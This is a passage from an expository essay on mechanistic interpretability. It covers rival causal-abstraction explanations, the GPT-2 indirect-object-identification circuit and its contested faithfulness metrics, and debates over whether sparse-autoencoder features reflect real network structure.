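The theorem also resembles the railway-map objection to structural realism. Newman (1928) raised this objection in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. In Sutter's theorem, the patterns of activity are the objects, the algorithm is the map, and the translation supplies the relations that make the patterns match the algorithm.

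Russell could have replied that only important relations count, but he would then have needed a way to identify them. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* suggests ranking a structure lower if someone could construct it only with the help of an earlier theory. This rule counts equally against the non-linear translations and the rotations, because researchers train both on the algorithm's own answers.

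### Restricting the translations

The usual solution is to limit which translations researchers may use, typically to rotations and other linear ones. This works against Sutter's examples because a rotation is too simple to compute much of the algorithm itself. But a linear translation may miss information that a network stores in another form. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, which record a symbol's position in the size of a pattern and its identity in the pattern's direction. Researchers therefore risk overlooking a real mechanism if they allow only simple translations, and finding one that isn't there if they allow complicated ones. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

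Geiger and colleagues prefer a different restriction. They let any translation count as an implementation in a minimal sense, but they expect a good explanation to help predict what happens in new cases. If a child solves the matching-pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing relations, she should also manage a version with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. In one of Sutter's own experiments on networks, the non-linear translation failed this kind of test when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences.

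Neither restriction removes the rival explanations in the XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to neurons, without rotation, which was already stricter than allowing any linear translation. XOR has only four inputs, so there are no new cases to predict unless researchers try values between 0 and 1. Shagrir raises the corresponding problem for Chalmers, that one system can satisfy Chalmers's conditions for several different automata at once.

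### Accepting more than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the network. They note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe a system differently but give the same predictions. On this view, researchers can keep the competing explanations without choosing between them.

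That is reasonable for explanations that make the same predictions about everything their users will ever do. All perfect placements match the network on the interchange interventions for their own variables, but rival explanations can predict different results for other interventions. For example, an experimenter can tell "not U" from "V and not U" by forcing both U and V to 0 and reading the output. Someone who plans to edit the network has a reason to care about the result and, unlike a physicist choosing between Bohm's theory and many-worlds, can get it in seconds.

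### Simplicity and other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote *Evaluating Explanations* partly because researchers had already run into this problem. Two teams had published explanations of the same network that could not both be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging such rivals by their *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

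| Tradition | Main virtues |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | Makes the observed data probable, rules out a lot, and is plausible given what we already know |
| Thomas Kuhn | Is consistent, simple and broad in scope, and succeeds on data that played no part in creating it |
| Karl Popper and David Deutsch | Could turn out to be false, and is hard to vary |
| Nomological | Appeals to general laws |

They define several of these mathematically. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

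log(accuracy) − complexity.

Any change must therefore make the explanation fit worse, or complicate it at least as much as it improves the fit. *Co-explanation* is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability an explanation gives to all the observations together divided by the product of the probabilities it gives to each one separately. Suppose two lamps are on, and the explanation is that both depend on one switch, which is on half the time. Each lamp has a probability of ½ of being on, and so does the pair. The product of the separate probabilities is ¼, so the ratio is 2 and the score is one bit. Two unconnected lamps would score zero. Unification is the average of this score over the data the explanation leads us to expect.

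Simplicity rules out some of the 12 placements in the XOR network. Two of the four formulas compute XOR and then check again that at least one input is 1, so they are needlessly long. The other two have four and five logical operations, but they are the same algorithm with 0 and 1 swapped, so preferring the shorter one reflects only the notation and nothing about the network. The shorter formula still has two placements, which no measure of simplicity can separate because they differ only in which neuron carries "at least one input is 1". Méloux and colleagues also conclude that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

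Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These can rank the same explanations differently. The simplest explanation also may not match what the network learned in training, since a network with spare neurons may well use more of them than it needs.

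Unification looks more promising, because the networks trained on several gates had fewer explanations for each gate, though training on up to six gates did not bring the number down to one either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit research poorly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and pay little attention to how circuits share parts. They also find few general laws about which circuits to expect in a network.

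### Asking for several kinds of evidence

The last reply is that no single test should be enough. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework by Vilas and colleagues that draws on neuroscience and requires explanations at several levels, each tested in several ways. Perrin's thirteen determinations made a strong case for molecules in a similar way.

Combining the tests would probably eliminate most of the rival explanations. In the networks trained without noise, an average of 107,000 interpretations matched the activations, but fewer than ten placements matched under interventions. The comparison is rough because the second search covered far fewer algorithms. Méloux and colleagues added the results of the two searches and did not report how many explanations would pass both tests.

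They also tested each circuit only by running it alone. A stricter test would also examine what the omitted parts do, which Méloux and colleagues note is a requirement of full causal abstraction. The two remaining placements of "at least one input is 1" would fail this test. Each has perfect interchange intervention accuracy, which means that copying the activation of either neuron alone can change the network's output. Each explanation therefore omits a neuron that affects the output, and a complete account would have to include both.

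## Indirect object identification in GPT-2: a circuit in a language model and its rivals

Language models contain too many possible circuits to search them all, so researchers find circuits by experiment. One of the best-known is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this circuit to explain how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. Other researchers have since tested the circuit, and their results depend heavily on how they test it.

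### How the heads arrive at "Mary"

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any name that appears twice, and giving the remaining name. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does much the same, using 26 of its 144 attention heads.

At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Four induction heads get the same information indirectly, by attending to the word after the first "John", "went", where two previous-token heads have already copied information about "John".

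At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and reduce later heads' attention to that name. Three name-mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it into the output. Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because this limits the loss from confident mistakes. The other eight heads are backups.

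Wang and colleagues measured the model's success by subtracting its score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. The difference averaged 3.56, enough to make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. The experimenter replaces what one head sends to one destination with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names, while the other heads keep their original outputs. If the lead changes, the connection matters. They traced the circuit from the output to the name movers, then to the S-inhibition heads, and finally to the heads that detect the repetition.

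They also tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on, by patching in signals with the wrong position, the wrong name or both. A simple formula fitted the six combinations they tried:

lead ≈ 2.31P + 0.99N.

P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one. N is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. When both signals were reversed, the formula gave a lead of −3.30 and the measured lead was −3.16, so the model now gave "John" the higher probability. Position evidently mattered more than the name.

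### The circuit's test results

Wang and colleagues then ran the circuit alone, replacing the activity of every other head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The lead was 3.10, 87 per cent of the full model's. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups or the negative name movers, had a lead within 0.1 of the full model's. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would therefore be better, even though it leaves out heads that affect the output.

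For this reason they also tested completeness. If a circuit C contains everything the model M uses, then removing the same set of heads K from both should have the same effect on the lead, F. The incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

The score was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class, such as the name movers. When they searched for the most damaging sets, it rose as high as 3.09, most of the model's original lead. The simpler circuit did about as badly on this test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit fails the hardest version of it.

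The circuit did help the researchers predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two mentions of John. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4 per cent of these passages, compared with 0.7 per cent of the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the errors.

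This is better evidence of predictive value than the CLIP example, because the researchers knew the circuit before they looked for the mistake. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found the same weakness without the circuit. The circuit also didn't let them predict how often the model would fail. In the new sentences, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, which their account did not cover.

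### Backup heads

Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the lead fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that normally contribute little, called backup heads, began to copy "Mary" instead. They kept the eight backup heads with the largest effects and describe the cut-off as arbitrary. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network.

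Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it makes ablations hard to interpret. Suppose head A adds 4 to the right answer's score, and head B adds 4 minus whatever A adds. Normally A adds 4 and B adds nothing. Without A, B adds 4, so the score stays the same. Removing only B doesn't change the score either. Someone who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither head mattered, but removing both lowers the score by 4.

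In the intact network, B looks just like a head C that never does anything. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements of individual parts of an intact network cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. To tell the two apart, they ablate each head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and measure how much its effect grows. In the example, B's effect grows from 0 to 4 and C's stays at 0.

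On GPT-2 small, the method ranked a backup above a non-backup in 94 per cent of comparisons, against 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, their method's figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the backups seem to compensate for the name movers in particular. One limitation is that researchers must already know which main heads to remove. Another is that the list of correct answers was the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had chosen with their arbitrary cut-off.

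Backup heads explain only part of the self-repair in this task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of it to the two negative name movers, which attend less to the name when the name movers are removed and so subtract less from its score.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that self-repair also occurs on ordinary text, in models of several sizes and families, although the repair is usually incomplete. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head did nothing in the intact model.

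### How the score depends on the measurement

The figure of 87 per cent also depends on several choices that Wang and colleagues made when they measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then tested the circuit again while varying three choices:

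- whether to ablate whole heads or only the individual connections outside the circuit
- whether to replace activity with an average or with activity from one other sentence
- whether to distinguish between word positions.

Some combinations scored above 100 per cent and others below zero. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' own hypothesis, which used individual connections and specific word positions, had a median score well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

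The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 2 on both. Adding up the leads before dividing gives 4 ÷ 5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 125 per cent, because the two percentages are 50 and 200. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

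Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. A percentage can get that large when the full model's lead is close to zero, so the outliers may not mean much. The general spread is a more serious problem, because a circuit can match the model on average by scoring too high on some sentences and too low on others.

Some of the choices test different things about the model. Replacing a head's activity with an average removes information about which name is correct but keeps the information that the next word should be a name. Setting the activity to zero removes both. A circuit that passes the first test explains how the model chooses between names. To pass the second, the circuit must also explain why the model produces a name at all.

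Miller and colleagues found the same ambiguity even when they knew the algorithm, in a tiny transformer compiled from code. One connection carried only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. It belongs to the circuit if the experimenter replaces its activity with zeros, but not if the experimenter substitutes its activity from another input, which is identical. They conclude that researchers have to specify the ablation as part of the task. That would resolve this disagreement, but not the variation from one sentence to the next.

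### Thousands of analyses of one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined what such choices would mean for an audit. European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same software would file the same account. The paper is a single-author preprint that covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, indirect object identification.

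Mahale fixed the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The combinations differed in the circuit search algorithm, the type of ablation, the measure of success and several other respects. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the selection rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate it and how many components it involves.

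The statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement, 41 per cent of the total, described a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28 per cent, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of the edges (connections) found in either circuit.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, out of 32,491 in the model. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.1 per cent on this measure, even if the larger contains the smaller. Mahale's counts imply that about 18 per cent of all pairs were of these two sizes. Comparing only circuits of equal size reduces the disagreement considerably.

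| Circuits compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All circuits | 73% |
| Circuits selected with the same measure of success | 59% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42% |

At a fixed size, the discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones, so they contain information about the model. However, this advantage comes entirely from circuits with 200 edges or fewer. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits were more consistent, because a random selection of that size touches almost every component and nearly always produces the same statement. Mahale concludes that the evidence is not reliable enough to file, but does not claim that circuits are worthless.

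### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that two circuits with few edges in common might still be samples of one mechanism. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as they continued a repeated sequence, such as giving D after "A B C D ... A B C". The researchers divided words into four bands by how common they are, added a mixed condition, and ran the same search three times for each condition in each model, producing 75 circuits.

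The circuits were less specialised than they looked. Their edges overlapped by 37 to 79 per cent on average, depending on the model, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. But the edges that seemed particular to one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to produce about 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. This shared core includes many previous-token and induction heads, which are kinds of head that Wang and colleagues also found in GPT-2 small.

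Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. They then applied the same search and comparison and found different circuits that did not perform each other's tasks.

Mahale replies that the circuits in GPT-2 small are not interchangeable in this way. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of sentences, almost exactly what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

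That reply is weaker than it looks, because many of Mahale's circuits barely performed the task. About a third had only 10 edges, and average accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on circuit size, when guessing between the two names would give 50 per cent. If two circuits fail for different reasons, they aren't rival explanations of how the model succeeds. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits that mostly worked. Those from the four larger models kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy.

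The search method may explain some of this. Mahale used fast methods that estimate each edge's importance from gradients, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues removed edges one at a time and measured the effect. When they tried one of the gradient methods on the copying task, circuits of the same size recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the larger models' accuracy.

Kappa is also less informative for accurate circuits. Two circuits that are each right 95 per cent of the time can disagree only on the few sentences where one of them is wrong, and their errors may fall on different sentences even if they get the rest right in the same way. The same caution applies to treating high agreement as evidence for a common mechanism. In the larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of individual examples. Their accuracy was between 88 and 96 per cent, so they would have agreed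 on roughly 79 to 92 per cent even if their errors were unrelated. The shared core is much stronger evidence for a common mechanism than this agreement.

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words in the task, while Mahale changed only the analysis. One mechanism could copy both rare and common words, and analysts using different settings could still describe it differently. Someone could check this by testing whether the accurate circuits in Mahale's collection share a core that accounts for most of their performance on the task, but neither study reports that test. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the analysis on a Pythia model but has not yet run it.

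Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn that many studies measure a circuit's accuracy while keeping every outgoing connection of its components, instead of only the connections that the search selected. In their largest model, doing this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points, so a study that used this test would have greatly overestimated how much those connections could do by themselves.

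### Neurons that matter without carrying the answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines smaller units in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The experimenter chose groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. One question was, in effect, which villain opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. The main character is Simba, and the right answer is "Scar".

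Copying the activity of 12 selected neurons from a run on "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" made the models prefer "Simba". The same method worked on 28 of 32 such two-step questions, while copying 12 random neurons never changed an answer. But changing the answer rarely required all 12. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer.

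These results support Mahale's view that an explanation can be based on one set of parts when another would have worked equally well. They do not show that the separate subsets use different mechanisms, since all 12 neurons could carry parts of the same signal. Patching in activity from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect came from general disruption.

Setting neurons to zero can make a model's answers worse even if the neurons don't store the relevant facts. In an experiment on capital cities, zeroing 12 neurons reduced a small Qwen model's preference for the right capital by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But the 12 neurons' activity was nearly the same for every question, and replacing it with activity from a question about another capital changed almost nothing. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from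 these neurons, and there was no sign that the signal contained the answer.

### What an ablation result supports

Researchers could avoid some of these disputes by making claims no stronger than their experiments allow. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung covers associations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

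All three rungs apply to GPT-2's name movers. Wang and colleagues found that the more attention these heads pay to a name, the more strongly they raise its score, which is an association. Knocking out all three heads lowers the average lead by 5 per cent on one set of sentences, which is the effect of an intervention. The claim that the model without these heads would have answered "John" to a particular sentence belongs on the highest rung, and the average does not support it.

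Joshi and colleagues say that an ablation in circuit research shows only that the chosen intervention changes behaviour on the prompts tested. It does not show that the circuit is the only possible location of the behaviour, or that the result will hold on other prompts. Miller and colleagues found variation between sentences, which is a good reason for this caution.

Joshi and colleagues also regard most claims on the highest rung as impossible to verify without further controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for simple cases. An experimenter who has the weights can rerun the same sentence without the name movers and see what the model outputs, whereas nobody can observe how a patient who has already taken a drug would have fared without it. It is harder to know which change in activity counts as changing only one idea, such as "John is the repeated name".

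An ablation can also fail to reveal what a part does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance (changing a part changes the behaviour) from causal role (the job the part performs). In one of their examples, suddenly silencing a brain region stops a zebra finch from singing properly, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss disrupts other regions that normally receive its signals, so the silencing experiment alone would give a misleading idea of what the region does.

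The neurons in the capital-city experiment are causally relevant, but nobody has shown what role they play. The evidence for the role of the S-inhibition heads is better. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads steer the name movers away from "John", and then found that patching them shifted the name movers' attention back towards "John". Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which researchers state what a part does and predict where the effects of changing it should appear.

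They also note that an algorithm can stay much the same across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. Mahale's statements cover only a circuit's location and number of components, so they cannot show whether two circuits with different edges share an algorithm. To tell, someone would have to work out what the heads in each circuit do, as Wang and colleagues did by hand for one circuit.

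## Sparse features in language models: found in the network or made by the method

Wang and colleagues described what individual attention heads in GPT-2 do. Researchers who tried to do the same for neurons in language models mostly failed, because most neurons seemed *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things. Many of them turned instead to *sparse features*, which are patterns across many neurons that a second network picks out. These features often look meaningful, but researchers disagree about whether the language model computes with them or the second network creates them.

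### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

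The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent five features as directions in a plane, spaced 72° apart. To read a feature, a later layer measures how far the activity extends along that feature's direction. If only feature A is present, with a strength of 1, the reading is 1 for A, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU leaves 0.69 for A and 0 for the rest.

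This fails when certain pairs of features occur together. If A and C are both present and B lies between them, the readings are 0.19 for A, 0.19 for C and 0.62 for B. The same subtraction then leaves only B, even though B is absent. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a given pair occurs together once in 10,000 inputs.

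Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since each of the two neurons in this example responds to several features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a network like this as simulating a larger one, with noise that increases with the number of neurons it simulates. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other and each is at 45° to both neurons, the features don't overlap, yet both neurons respond to both features.

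The way language models represent tokens provides more direct evidence. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens but only 768 numbers in its residual stream, so at most 768 tokens could have directions at right angles to one another. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined the output layers of models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that all the tokens had directions and that the overlaps between them shrank in inverse proportion to the model's width, as expected if the directions were spread out almost at random. But this result concerns tokens in the output layer, so it does not show that neurons in the middle of the model mix unrelated ideas.

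### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, researchers need a way to recover the directions without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations, x, from one place in a language model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W x + c)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b.

The first line turns the activations into n feature strengths, f₁ to fₙ, using the weights W and constants c. The second line multiplies each strength by its direction, d, and adds everything up, together with a constant b. The result, x̂, should be close to x. The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers. Training adjusts W, c, the directions and b to minimise the loss

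L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ),

averaged over a large number of activations.

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the copy, so it penalises inaccuracy. The second term is the total strength of all the features, multiplied by λ (lambda), a number the researcher chooses. It penalises using many features at once. Without it, a dictionary with spare entries could rewrite the same activations perfectly in endless ways, most of them meaningless. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. The researcher also fixes the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

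As a side effect, the penalty understates the strength of features and removes weak ones. Suppose a feature has strength s, is recorded with strength f, and doesn't overlap with any others. Its loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 3 is recorded as 2.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 is left out of the description. Some later designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising their total strength.

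The penalty can also change which features appear. Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" as directions at right angles, and a red triangle activates each with a strength of 3. A dictionary with separate entries for the two describes the activity exactly, with a total strength of 6. A single entry pointing halfway between them is also exact, but with a strength of only √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24. If red triangles are common and the dictionary has room, training will tend to add an entry for them, even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

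### Evidence that the features are real

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A human rater scored neurons and autoencoder features on a scale that went up to 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not even guess what the neuron represented.

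In 2024, Anthropic scaled the method up by training three autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and also to photographs of the bridge. The autoencoder was trained only on activity from text, so the interpretation of the feature as representing the bridge also fit a new kind of input. The response to photographs would be hard to explain if the feature were only a pattern in English spelling.

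The researchers also intervened on the features. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned up a feature that was active on mistakes in computer code, the model reported an error in code that had none. Effects like these are better evidence than a good label, because someone who knew only the label could roughly predict them.

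Still, ten times the usual maximum is far outside the model's normal range. The experiment shows that activity in this direction can make Claude talk about the bridge, but not that the feature does the same job at ordinary strengths. The dictionary was also incomplete. It had entries for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs, although Claude could name them all, and almost two thirds of its 34 million entries never became active in a large sample of text.

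Some features look less precise on closer examination. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions a supposed "God" feature that might also be active on anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes on text with no apparent connection. People tend to name a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly, and these can be a small part of what activates it.

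### Random networks and a dead salmon

A description could fit a feature well even if the network had learned nothing. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Thomas Heap and his co-authors tested this by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature, and they scored each description by how well it predicted which new passages would activate the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of both kinds of network with similar accuracy.

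This result is understandable because a random transformer still receives real text, and its activity at each position depends heavily on the token there. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find an entry that is correctly described as active on the word "bridge". The pattern comes from the text and passes through the random network. Heap and his co-authors suggest that the data may already contain many sparse, overlapping features, which random weights largely preserve.

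In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues made a similar point about brain scans. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The scan divided the fish into 8,064 small volumes. At a common threshold, which chance alone crosses once in a thousand tests, about eight of these should look active. Sixteen did, and some were in the brain. None looked active after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

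Joshi and colleagues cite the salmon as a warning to interpretability researchers, who also test many hypotheses on high-dimensional data. Méloux and Portet, who counted the explanations of the XOR networks, have since worked with others to develop the comparison. They argue that an explanation of a trained network should have to do better than one the same method produces for a random network. Running the method on a random network is a *null test*, because it measures what the method finds when there is nothing of the relevant kind to find.

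The null test gives more reason to doubt the scores than to doubt the features. Heap and his co-authors accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, and they recommend measuring how abstract a feature is. A feature that is active on one word could come from a random network, but one that is active on both the Greek name of a bridge and a photograph of it almost certainly could not. Steering also passes the test, since a network with random weights produces gibberish whichever direction a researcher amplifies. But these replies rely on a few striking features, and they do not show that the average feature in a dictionary of millions would pass.

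### Different dictionaries from one network

If features are parts of the network, training a second autoencoder on it should yield the same ones. Bricken and colleagues found that features split as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one of which was active when the data encoded ordinary text.

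Splitting could be harmless if it only adds detail, as a map of counties does to a map of countries. Patrick Leask and his colleagues tested this in 2025 by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes. Some features from the larger dictionary made the smaller one more accurate, so they described something missing from it. Others could only replace features the smaller dictionary already had, so the larger one partly divided the same material in a different way.

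They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, to test whether the features had parts. The feature for "Einstein" split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". With about four parts per feature, the second dictionary accounted for a little over half of the variation among the directions in the first. Leask and his colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find a standard set of units. The red triangle example shows one reason to expect this, since giving a combination its own entry lowers the penalty when the combination is common enough.

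Chance also affects the dictionary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,072 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the *seed*, the number that determines the random starting weights. The runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Perrin's case for atoms depended on thirteen methods giving nearly the same number, whereas here repeated runs of one method on the same network produced mostly different features.

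Two dictionaries from different training runs may contain different features that span the same subspace. Suppose one has features that point along 0° and 90° in some plane, and the other has features that point along 45° and 135°. The closest match between the two pairs has an overlap of cos 45°, or 0.71, so a researcher with a strict threshold would conclude that they share nothing. But both pairs span the same plane, so removing all activity in that plane would have the same effect on the language model whichever dictionary the researcher used. Researchers reported in 2026 that such subspaces can be stable across runs even when the individual features are not.

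A stable subspace is good evidence that the network stores some kind of information there, but it does not show that the label on any one direction inside it is correct. The linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied had the same ambiguity, since rotating the middle layer left every output unchanged.

Joshi and colleagues think researchers should expect disagreement from a method that only observes activity, because observations provably cannot determine hidden variables uniquely without further assumptions. They recommend giving the autoencoder pairs of texts that differ in a few ways. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the things that changed, though not their order or scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, no analysis of the pairs can separate them.

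### Sparse features against simple probes

Someone who wants to use features for a practical purpose may not care whether they are unique. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested features on one such task, detecting prompts in which a user tries to get a model to do something harmful, and compared them with a linear probe trained on labelled examples.

The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data. A detector based on the single best sparse feature was much worse and could not fit the training examples. A detector that combined about 20 features fit the training examples and did well on similar prompts, but did noticeably worse than the probe on new kinds of prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

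Another of the team's tests suggests that this happened because the autoencoder's copy of the activity had lost information. A linear probe trained on the copy also did worse on new kinds of prompt than one trained on the original. After these results, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Researchers at Stanford got a similar result with AxBench, a set of tests for finding and controlling concepts in language models. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on Stanford's website, notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on these tests, and that training them is more art than science. The result also weakens the evidence from steering. If a direction calculated by averaging a few labelled examples steers a model better than the dictionary's entry, successful steering is not a reason to think that the dictionary found the network's own units.

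Researchers can use a dictionary to find a feature nobody expected, then train a probe to detect it reliably. A probe alone is not enough for this, because it can only detect something a researcher has already thought of and labelled. The comparisons with probes did not test dictionaries as a way to discover features. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which link features into the steps behind a particular answer, also require features for many concepts rather than a detector for one.

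### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

All this work assumed that single neurons were unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main meaning. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view by co-authoring the 2020 work that introduced superposition and founding OpenAI's project to explain neurons. He calls the essay an informal "working hypothesis", and it has not been peer reviewed.

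His main example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which prompted Olah's complaint about a "car and cat detector". Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

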